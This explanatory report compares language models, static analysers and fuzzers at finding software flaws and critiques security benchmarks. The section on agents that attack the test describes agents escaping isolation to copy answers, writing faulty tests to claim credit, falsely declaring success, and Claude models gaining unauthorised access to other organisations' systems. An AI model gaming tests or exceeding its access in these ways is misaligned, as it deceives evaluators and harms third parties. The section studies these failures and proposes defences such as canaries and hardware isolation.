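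SEC-bench is a smaller benchmark, with 200 tasks from 29 real software projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a late-2026 score of 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, not the original 200 tasks, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that repeats OpenAI's results.

### Finding a flaw without a description

Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz benchmark, named after the Google service whose software it uses, tests whether a model can find flaws without hints. The model gets one of about 830 entry points, which are places where a fuzzer can feed input to a program. The programs come from 228 projects and are fully patched. A crash that involves misuse of memory earns 0.2 points, and the score rises to 1.0 as the model gains more control over the program.

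The relevant figure for finding flaws is the share of attempts that score above zero. Opus 4.8 scored above zero in 61.5% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports 78.7% for that model and 79.4% for Opus 5, and considers Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 roughly equal at finding flaws. The three differ much more at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4.

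It is unclear why the finding score has stopped rising. The models may have reached a limit, or some of the patched programs may have no flaw left that an input could trigger from that entry point. Nobody has a complete list of the remaining flaws, so the 80% doesn't measure recall. A model that finds one of a program's ten flaws gets the same credit for discovery as one that finds all ten.

Newer benchmarks are more demanding. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find, demonstrate and repair flaws, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model failed most of FrontierCyber's medium and hard challenges but discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has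 since reported that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

### Complete challenges

Cybench has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into practice systems or solve security puzzles to obtain a secret text, the flag. Grading only requires checking whether the agent obtained the flag. Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks and left out five for technical reasons. For those 35, *Cybench*, a page on the same site as the system card summary, lists single-attempt success rates of 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic then stopped using the benchmark. CVE-Bench also has 40 tasks, but they come from 26 real software projects.

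A perfect score on Cybench shows that a model can complete a task without help. But contest designers put in a flaw, check that it can be exploited and tell the players it exists. Engineers reviewing their own company's code don't know in advance whether it contains an exploitable flaw.

In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers on language models that attack systems and found that the median test collection had only 15 tasks. They doubt that contest tasks fully represent professional penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems. They cite evidence that people can apply what they learn in contests to real assignments, but this may not be true of models.

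Live contests at least avoid the problem of old tasks. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions, and it came 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

### How a good score can mislead

Most flaws in benchmarks are public, so a model may have read about them in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often models reproduced flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reproduced 7.7% of the older flaws and 8.0% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but only 142 flaws were newer than its training data, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that contamination had little effect. This is less reassuring for 2026 models, whose training data may include all 1,507 flaws, since the newest became public in April 2025.

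ExploitBench, a related benchmark, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39% on a version dated June to August 2026. The newer tasks may simply be harder, but anyone who saw only the 100% would still expect far too much from the model on a recent flaw.

Benchmarks also become saturated when scores get too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones. Anthropic retired CyberGym for this reason by September 2026, although its best score in the June card was 83.8%. The practical maximum may be below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. After GPT-4.1 had screened the task descriptions, people checked 300 of them and found 96% adequate. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,507 descriptions would be too vague or otherwise unsuitable.

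A benchmark can hide large differences between models when they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on several such benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some early doubts about Mythos Preview came from people who had tested an older version.

Graders also make mistakes. ExploitGym, a successor to CyberGym, requires a working attack that uses one particular flaw. The agent proves that its attack worked by retrieving a secret text. A language model then judges whether the agent used the intended flaw, because agents sometimes take an easier route. In Anthropic's runs, each model judged its own attempts. A lenient judge couldn't pass a failed attack, but it could pass one that used the wrong flaw.

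CyberGym does not count false alarms. An agent can submit inputs repeatedly, seeing the result each time, and its score depends only on whether it eventually succeeds. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes wrongly declared success. The benchmark gives no extra penalty for these errors, but a software maintainer would have to investigate each false report.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. More reasoning raised GPT-5's CyberGym score from 7.7% to 22.0%. Four different agent programs running GPT-4.1 had similar scores, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one did alone. A company that counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can therefore report a much higher score than one that allows a single attempt.

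A benchmark score sometimes comes from a different model than the one it is attributed to. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has safeguards that intercept security-related requests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps passed such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Anthropic measured the Mythos 5 scores with the safeguards off, and most customers can't use the model that way.

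### Agents that attack the test

An agent that is good at breaking into systems may find it easier to steal a benchmark's answers than to work them out. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical benchmark called BrokenBench. The agent has to find flaws in C programs inside an isolated environment, and the answers are stored outside it on the same machine. An agent that escapes can copy the answers and score 100% without reading any of the programs.

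The example is fictional, but the paper cites an audit that found ways to cheat on every task in some well-known coding benchmarks. Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a faulty setup connected security tests to the internet and Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

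Abdelnabi and colleagues want test designers to assume that the agent will attack the test. Their measures include isolation enforced by hardware and storing the answers where the agent has no access rights. They would also hide random values, called canaries, in places that an honest solver has no reason to visit, and void the score if one turns up in an agent's output. Designers could also pay for an agent to try to cheat, and treat the benchmark as effectively secure if the agent fails after spending, say, $10,000. That conclusion would hold only until a more capable model came out, so they would have to repeat the exercise regularly.

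Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest updating benchmarks as they age, much as a consumer price index changes its basket of goods to match what people buy. New tasks make scores harder to compare from year to year, so they suggest keeping a stable set for that purpose and adding tasks from recent disclosures and contests. Agents could write the new tasks more cheaply than experts, but tasks written by a model with the same blind spots as the one under test wouldn't reveal them.

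The third problem is that agents behave differently from run to run and write their own code. In another BrokenBench example, an agent writes a faulty test program, sees it crash and gets credit for finding a flaw in the target. CyberGym largely avoids this because its grader runs the submitted input on its own copies of the target. For other benchmarks, the paper recommends recording the agent's actions from outside its environment. It also recommends repeating runs and reporting the worst result and the spread alongside the average. Repeating runs can be expensive, since one full CyberGym run cost about $3,000 in 2025 even without extended reasoning. The paper doesn't test how much its remedies would change existing scores.

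### Checklist for a published score

1. What did the model receive? A description of the flaw makes the task much easier, and a single function may not contain enough information for a correct answer.
2. What counted as success? A matching label, any crash, the intended flaw and another model's approval are very different standards.
3. Does the score account for false alarms? If not, it gives no idea how much time people would spend on wrong reports.
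4. Were the flaws public before the model's training data ended? Results on newer flaws are better evidence.
5. How close are the best models to the maximum? Small differences near the top mean little.
6. How many tasks and attempts were there, and did the tester leave any tasks out?
7. Which model answered, in which version and with which safeguards? A team should look for results from the configuration it can actually use.

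## Finding flaws in code: language models and static analysers

A team that already runs a static analyser needs to know how many more flaws a language model would find, and how many more false alarms it would raise. Researchers have compared the two on programs ranging from a few pages of C# to parts of the Linux kernel. The models usually found more flaws than the analysers, though the best of each were nearly equal in an October 2026 comparison by a company that sells a static analyser. The gap depends a lot on which rules the analyser ran and how the researchers counted.

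### Ten small C# programs

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, August 2025) tested three language models and three static analysers on ten C# projects. The projects contained 63 flaws, such as SQL injection, passwords written into the code and weak encryption. The largest project had 5,317 characters, about two printed pages, so each fitted into a single prompt. The table pools the published counts for all ten projects.

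| Tool | Reports | Correct reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 87% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 83% | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 76% | 79% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 67% | 74% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 33% | 81% |
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 21% | 87% |

The paper instead takes an equally weighted average of the ten projects' scores, which makes the analysers look worse. It counts precision as zero whenever a tool reports nothing, as SonarQube did on four projects. SonarQube therefore has the lowest average precision (57%), even though 13 of its 15 reports were correct. GPT-4.1 leads Snyk Code on F1 by 0.80 to 0.70 on the pooled counts and by 0.80 to 0.55 on the paper's averages.

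The test favoured the models in other ways too. Their prompt listed the kinds of flaw to look for, including all six that the paper gives as examples of flaws in the projects. One of the six was outdated libraries, which the makers of CodeQL and Snyk Code handle with separate tools. Even so, the models weren't reliable on libraries, since GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large both described current versions as outdated.

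The models always named the right file but never gave the right position within it. Gnieciak and Szandala still counted these reports as correct, an exception they made only for the models. They attribute the wrong positions to the way models break text into fragments, but the models may have miscounted lines in a long prompt. GPT-4.1 took 4 to 18 seconds per project, while CodeQL took more than three minutes. Scanning a project this small with GPT-4.1 would have cost a cent or two at 2025 prices.

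### Whole projects in C, C++ and Java

Real projects are too large to fit into one prompt. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 265 known flaws in real software, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The study first appeared in January 2026, and a later version added two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The percentages below pool the published counts for each language.

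| Tool | Recall, C/C++ | Precision, C/C++ | Recall, Java | Precision, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59% | 27% | 82% | 33% |
| Codex | 60% | 40% | 64% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| SpotBugs (Java only) | | | 15% | 2% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer (C/C++ only) | 0% | 0% | | |

All the precision figures are probably too low, because a warning about a different real flaw in the same file counted as false.

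The analysers missed so much partly because large projects have their own functions for common jobs, such as reserving and releasing memory, and the standard rules don't include them. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 50 memory leaks after giving four of the tools the names of these functions. The number of leaks found rose from 3 to 28 for CodeQL, from 34 to 45 for Codex and from 40 to 48 for Claude Code. Claude Code's lead over CodeQL shrank from 37 leaks to 20. A company that has already written rules for its own code can expect a smaller gap than the table suggests. But writing such rules takes expert time, and the agents had worked out many of the functions without help.

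The agents had more trouble with long files. They typically search a file for suspicious function names and then read the code around them. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent identified the function that reserved the memory, so both missed the leak.

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects and modules that have no list of known flaws. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 (20%) were false. Claude Code gave 131, of which 79% were false. The researchers sampled up to 300 CodeQL warnings per project, and 85% of the sample were false. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings on one project, the multimedia software GPAC. Of these, 4,827 were about a check that GPAC's programmers routinely leave out because the functions they call never return an empty result. Anyone who knew this could dismiss all 4,827 together.

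The study labelled 125 flaws in the CodeQL sample as real, compared with 35 from Codex and 28 from Claude Code. Most of them were in GPAC. CodeQL can therefore find many real flaws despite its low recall on known ones, but an engineer would have to read nearly seven warnings for each real flaw.

Codex labelled the warnings, including its own. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five true and five false warnings per tool and project, so the check should have covered every warning Codex reported.

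In 63% of the 5,896 false alarms, the tool had misjudged a particular point in the program, for example by treating a harmless operation as dangerous. Another 15% came from looking at too little of the surrounding program. Almost a third of the false alarms came from IRIS, which combines CodeQL with a language model, in this case the old GPT-4, so these totals are a poor guide to any one tool. CodeQL's own most common error was missing context (36%), followed by ignoring conditions that made the reported path impossible (20%). Claude Code most often misjudged an operation (42%).

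Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and took 15 minutes, while Claude Code cost $9.67 and took 13 minutes. CodeQL took 21 minutes on average and had no model fees. RepoAudit, a specialised detector that prompts a model about each path through the program in turn, cost as much as $1,248 on a single project and found at most 2 of the 110 flaws in C and C++.

The researchers picked the analysers' rules by hand, including 48 for CodeQL and 59 for Semgrep, to match the eight classes of flaw in the test. This is fairer than using every rule, because it avoids warnings about unrelated problems. But they chose the classes partly because the specialised detectors supported them, and they ran each model only once. The models may also have seen the known flaws in training, although the researchers found no sign in the session logs that the models relied on this.

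### Four WordPress plugins

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four plugins for the website software WordPress. The plugins ranged from 12,000 to 352,000 lines of PHP code, and each had one recently published flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Every model examined each plugin with five different prompts, three times per prompt.

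| Model | Known flaw found (of 60 attempts) | Same result in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 50% |

A model's overall score can stay the same even when its individual results change between runs. Qwen 3.5 scored exactly 35% in each of the three runs, but for half the combinations of plugin and prompt, it found the flaw in some runs and missed it in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, partly because it missed the same flaws in every run.

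No model found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin in any of 90 attempts. The plugin makes a visitor's text safe, then rearranges it in a way that undoes the protection. The logs show that models that reached this code identified the protective step and judged the code safe. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, which may have led models to skip the code. Opus 4.6 found the other three flaws in 38 of 45 attempts (84%), but its failures on Responsive Lightbox lowered its overall score to 63%.

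Semgrep, a tool that matches patterns in code, found none of the four flaws and reported 19 other issues. Neef and colleagues used the free edition with three public rule sets, and they acknowledge that better rules might have found more. Two of the five prompts named the class of flaw to look for, which gave the models help that Semgrep didn't have. A team could get the same help by repeating the prompt for each common class, but it would have more reports to read. The models produced over 1,600 findings, including 48 in one report by Claude. The researchers checked only whether the known flaw was among them, so the study doesn't give precision for the models or for Semgrep.

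The 360 scans took 32 hours, about five minutes each. The researchers ran the commercial models on ordinary subscriptions at about €20 a month. Four flaws is a very small sample, and one analyser with free rules can't represent static analysis as a whole.

### Snyk's own comparison

Static analysis did much better in October 2026, when *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Snyk Code with several AI products. All five researchers work for Snyk. Their benchmark has 108 flaws in 20 open-source web applications, written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, Python and Java. To get credit, a tool generally had to name the right class of flaw and locate, to within two lines, both where an attacker's data enters and the dangerous operation it reaches.

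| Tool | Flaws found (of 108) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 21% |
| Claude Code security review, Opus 5 | 85 | 75% |
| The same at lower effort, with Snyk Code's findings | 80 | 82% |
| Claude Code security review, Sonnet 5 | 73 | 74% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 21% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 13% |

The four-flaw difference between the top two could easily be chance. Snyk Code's precision is low partly because the benchmark covers only 14 classes of flaw. The reference list omits passwords and keys written into the code, for example, and Snyk Code reported 195 of those. Within the 14 classes, Snyk Code's precision was 69%, against 81% for Opus 5.

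Many of Opus 5's misses were due to its instructions. Claude Code's built-in security review excludes one kind of denial-of-service flaw and reports two other classes only at extremely high confidence. One of those two is open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site's link to send visitors elsewhere. Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 flaws in these three classes, and 16 with the benchmark's own prompt. That prompt also reversed the overall ranking. On 19 of the applications, Opus 5 found 93 of 105 flaws and Snyk Code found 87. This was a single extra run, about a month after the others, but it suggests that a few lines of instructions can matter more than the choice between a model and an analyser.

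The scores for Codex Security depend heavily on the two-line rule. GPT-5.6 Sol placed 80 of the flaws in the right file, but usually pointed to a line above the dangerous one, often the start of the function. Claude Code with Opus 5 matched 79 flaws even when the line had to be exact. In 2025, Gnieciak and Szandala saw language models fail to locate flaws, but the Opus 5 result shows that this is not a fixed limit of such models.

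Snyk Code found 82% of the flaws here, whereas CodeQL found 14% in the study by Li and colleagues. They are different products, tested on different kinds of flaws. Most of the flaws in Snyk's test involve outside data reaching a dangerous operation, which static analysers are designed to trace. Some come from demonstration applications, and Snyk's staff had AI models plant others. Flaws in published software have often survived years of checking, possibly with static analysers. Before release, developers tend to fix what their tools flag, so a collection of known flaws may contain an unusually large share that analysers can't find. If so, studies of known flaws underestimate how useful an analyser is while people are writing the code.

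Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in 8 minutes, while the AI products took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. Two extra sets of Claude Code runs cost at least $178 for 39 completed scans, or roughly $4.60 per application. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna but matched 11 fewer flaws.

### Newer models and weaker ones

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a flaw into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. It included no static analyser. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76%, GLM 5.3 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol found 56%, 20 percentage points less than GPT-6 Sol, which is one generation newer. The task was easier than searching a whole project, because the change showed the models where to look. Opus 5.5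 averaged 1.4 minutes and $0.44 per change.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. Scoring by file would have counted these as successes. An engineer acting on such a report might fix harmless code and leave the flaw in place.

Security review products didn't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8 points, mostly because it reported nothing on more of the changes. Anthropic's Defending Code, a set of instructions and tools for the same job, raised Opus 5.5's recall by about 8 points, but at around ten times the cost.

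Results are mixed for small models that a team can run itself. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compares several open general-purpose models, including Qwen 2.5, with Bandit, a static analyser for Python. The models' recall never exceeded 25%, and between 49% and 90% of their reports were false. *AgenticVulHunter* (2026) reports the opposite for a newer open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which clearly outperformed CodeQL, Semgrep and Snyk when it worked as an agent that starts from a changed line and explores related files. The age of the models and the way they worked could both explain the difference.

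### Combining a model with an analyser

The simplest way to combine a language model with a static analyser is to run both and merge their lists. In Snyk's test, Snyk Code and Opus 5 together found 101 of the 108 flaws, and the other Claude Code and Codex Security configurations added none. Snyk Code alone contributed 16 flaws, 13 of them within a single file, while Opus 5 alone contributed 12, 7 of them across several files. Opus 5 also did better on flaws that depend on what a user should be allowed to do, such as changing another customer's order; Snyk Code found none of the three. However, the merged list had 539 entries, compared with 114 for Opus 5 alone.

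Giving the analyser's findings to the model worked less well than merging. In one configuration, Claude Code had access to Snyk Code's results, yet it matched only 80 flaws, nine fewer than Snyk Code did alone. It must have left out some correct findings. But its list had only 97 entries, 82% of them correct, so this method suits a team with little time for checking.

A model can also write the project-specific rules that an analyser lacks. *QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for CodeQL. CodeQL first extracts the project's functions, and a model sorts them into those that bring in outside data, those that do something dangerous with data, and the rest. The model classifies each function three times, each time alongside different functions, and the system keeps the majority answer. The model then pairs entry points with dangerous operations and writes a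 rule for each pair. If CodeQL can't run a rule, another copy of the model suggests repairs. CodeQL then uses the finished rules to trace data through the code.

On ten Java projects with 62 known flaws, CodeQL's official rules found 24 and QLPro found 41. In QLPro, the model guesses what each function is for, which the official rules can't include for a project their writers have never seen. CodeQL then systematically searches every path that its rules describe, however long the files are. The repair step also matters. With one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 75% of the 1,924 rules worked and the system found 29 flaws, while with two copies, 91% of the rules worked.

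QLPro also found six previously unknown flaws, two of which developers had confirmed when the paper came out. Hu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the system raised, but with more than 1,700 working rules, there could be a great many.

IRIS works similarly, but it inserts the model's lists of functions into ready-made CodeQL queries and asks the model to review the results. Li and colleagues tested it on 105 Java flaws. IRIS with GPT-5.4 found 33, CodeQL found 17, and Claude Code found 82 without any such structure. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS almost halved the warnings but also reduced the flaws found from 43 to 33. When the steps are fixed, a better model can improve only the steps it performs. QLPro's advantage over plain CodeQL therefore doesn't show that it would beat a current agent, and nobody appears to have compared them.

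### Static analysers as a yardstick

Researchers also use static analysers to judge whether code written by a language model is secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine studies from 2025 on generating secure code or the quality of generated code. Eight used static analysers, and four of those had no human inspection.

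To test how far such verdicts can be trusted, two reviewers then examined 1,080 samples of code that GPT-4o had written and revised. One reviewer labelled every sample according to whether it contained one particular weakness, and the other checked a tenth of the samples. They judged 61% of the samples secure.

| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Samples classified as secure | 60% | 80% |
| Verdicts that matched the human one | 65% | 61% |
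| Recall | 54% | 34% |
| Precision | 52% | 67% |

Semgrep's total is almost the same as the human one, but only because its false positives and missed vulnerabilities nearly cancelled out. A program that called every sample secure would have matched the human verdict 61% of the time, as often as CodeQL did. However, CodeQL's recall and precision imply a match of about 68%, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. When both tools flagged a sample, they were right 76% of the time, but together they caught only 30% of the vulnerable samples.

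The samples were short pieces of code, and GPT-4o had already criticised and revised its own work, which may have removed the mistakes that are easiest to detect. The tools might do better on ordinary code. But if an analyser misses nearly half of the flaws or more, its findings make a poor answer key, because a model loses marks for every real flaw it finds that the analyser missed. Snyk's previous benchmark had this problem because it used Snyk Code's findings as the correct answers. For the 2026 version, Tal and colleagues confirmed each flaw by showing that an attack on it worked.

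## Finding flaws in running software: AI agents, fuzzers and symbolic execution

A static analyser's warning is unconfirmed until someone shows that the program misbehaves. Fuzzers and symbolic execution tools can show this themselves. AI agents now can too, by reading the code, guessing what is wrong and running the program to check. How well agents compare with the older tools depends mostly on whether the program gives a visible sign when something goes wrong.

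### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google's agent Big Sleep produced one of the first well-known results. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in the database software SQLite, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google's researchers then ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same error. By August 2025, Google had announced a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep.

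The same month, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of those, and found 18 others that were already in the software. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million. Its system combined language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution, so its victory doesn't show how much the models contributed.

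### A thousand projects that fuzzers had already searched

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test that Anthropic runs regularly on its own models. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points across about 1,000 open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on five levels of severity, from a basic crash (level 1) to complete control over what the program does next (level 5). The results date from April 2026.

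| Model | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, produced a little over twice as many low-level crashes as either earlier model. It improved more at exploiting crashes than at finding them. At level 5, it took control of ten fully patched programs, while the other two models took control of none. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for either skill, and attribute the gains to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is some of the best evidence that a general-purpose model can do this work without special security training.

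The 595 crashes came from less than 9% of the entry points, and several may have had the same cause. Mythos 5 later achieved 80% on Anthropic's smaller OSS-Fuzz benchmark, but a better model probably explains only part of the difference. Anthropic may have picked more promising entry points for the smaller benchmark or allowed each attempt more time.

The April test also compared Anthropic's models only with one another. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results, puts Mythos Preview at most a few weeks ahead of the existing trend on security. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several other benchmarks, so it might have found about as many crashes from the 7,000 entry points, but there seems to be no published result for it.

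Google had been fuzzing many of these projects for years, so the crashes that fuzzers find easily were mostly gone before the models started. A model that finds one of the remaining flaws has found something the fuzzers missed. But the test can't show whether models or fuzzers would do better on new software that nobody has searched, where a fuzzer might find dozens of crashes on its first night. The models also benefited from entry points that people had already prepared for fuzzing.

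One flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, shows what fuzzers can miss. A mistake from 2003 became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, and no fuzzer or human reviewer found it before Mythos Preview did. The flaw appears only when a video frame has tens of thousands of parts, whereas ordinary frames have a handful. Random changes to an ordinary file would almost never produce such a frame, but someone reading the code can see that the program stores each part's number in too small a space. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with this flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found other vulnerabilities.

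The maintainer of radare2, pancake, had a similar experience on a larger scale (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). radare2 is a tool for analysing compiled programs, with over a million lines of code. After years of fuzzing and static analysis, and after fixing everything that an OpenAI security tool had found earlier in the year, pancake received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service and spotted no false positives among them.

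The network software curl is a counterexample, because Mythos found only one low-severity flaw in it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, a penetration tester's forum post, discusses this result but notes that Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern. Other AI tools had already led to a few hundred fixes in curl, so there may have been little left to find. Code can therefore run short of easy flaws for language models, as it does for fuzzers, although radare2 shows that one AI tool may leave many flaws for the next one to find.

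### Twenty-one logic bugs

A computer can recognise all of the crashes in the OSS-Fuzz test without knowing what the program is for. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as not misusing memory, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Breaking a program-specific rule is a logic bug. Ordinary fuzzers miss logic bugs because the program usually carries on normally and gives a wrong answer.

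Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compares four ways of using a language model to find such bugs. An "oracle" here is anything that can tell a right result from a wrong one. The four methods were:

- **Agentic code review.** The model reads the source code and looks for mistakes.
- **Informal correctness proofs.** The model tries to prove that the program is correct, and any step it can't prove points to a possible bug, as Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, explains.
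- **Model-assisted fuzzing.** A fuzzer generates the inputs, and the model supplies checks to recognise a wrong result.
- **Model-driven symbolic execution.** The model directs a tool that works out which inputs lead to which parts of the program.

In the online shop, for example, a proof might start from the rule that customers can see only their own orders. The model would then try to show that every page displaying an order checks who is requesting it. If the page for reprinting an invoice has no such check, the proof fails there, and the model has found the bug.

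The test used 21 bugs that developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd (three) and Brotli (one) (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). The model received the unrepaired source code. In "blind" trials, it had to work out what rules the program should follow, while in "informed" trials the researchers also told it which rule the bug broke. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that gave different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions.

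Anthropic ran each method three times per bug with Claude Mythos 5 and counted a bug if any run found it.

| Method | Blind: source code only | Informed: source code and the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

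The figure of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading. Pogorelec reports that the model found those bugs by reading the source code while preparing to use the tool, and that the tool confirmed only two of them.

Code review's lead over proofs in the blind trials could easily be chance. At a minimum, the two methods disagreed about three bugs, all of which went to code review. If each method were equally likely to win a disagreement, all three would go the same way with a probability of

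2 × (1/2)³ = 25%.

The same calculation for 11 bugs against none gives about 0.1%, so the gap between code review and fuzzing is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, 17 of the 21 bugs came from two projects, and the result might differ for other kinds of software.

Telling the model the rule raised its score for proofs from 8 to 21, which suggests that its main difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do. A team might therefore get better results by writing down the rules its software must follow. It probably wouldn't score 20 or 21, though, because the researchers told the model exactly which rule was broken, while a team would have to give it a long list of rules, most of which the program obeys.

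The scoring was also generous because the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with no apparent penalty for wrong ones. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the bug, but some successes may have been lucky. The results also don't show how many false alarms an engineer would have had to read.

### Newer models and old memories

Anthropic also gave the blind code review task to nine of its models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one of the 21 bugs, and Opus 4.5 found five. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 found 13. Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15.

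Some of this improvement may come from memorisation, since all 21 bugs were public. When the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code, the newer models recalled some of them, according to Antipov. This check could also miss some memorised bugs. A model that can't describe an old bug when asked might still recognise the faulty code when shown it, and in the informed trials, the broken rule could have helped it recall the bug.

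The models can't have found everything from memory. In the old versions of the four projects, the models and methods together found 316 bugs besides the 21 in the test. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. In current software, the proof method found more than a hundred errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them. Anthropic's work also found security flaws, since fixed by the developers, in macOS and in Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module.

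### Why the result doesn't rank the methods in general

Reading code is a good way to find logic bugs because the text often states or implies the rules the code should follow. A function's name, its comments and the way other functions use it suggest what it should do, and a language model can compare this with what the code does. A fuzzer doesn't use these clues. It may have generated an input that triggered one of the 21 bugs, but without the right check, it would have discarded that input as harmless.

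Anthropic chose bugs that general-purpose checks don't catch, so an ordinary fuzzer was almost certain to do badly. A test on 21 memory errors in new code would probably give very different results. Fuzzers are fast, have no model fees, and sometimes crash a program in a place nobody suspected. Anthropic also sells the model used in the test, and the two winning methods depend on it most. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the test with other companies' models and with fuzzers set up by specialists.

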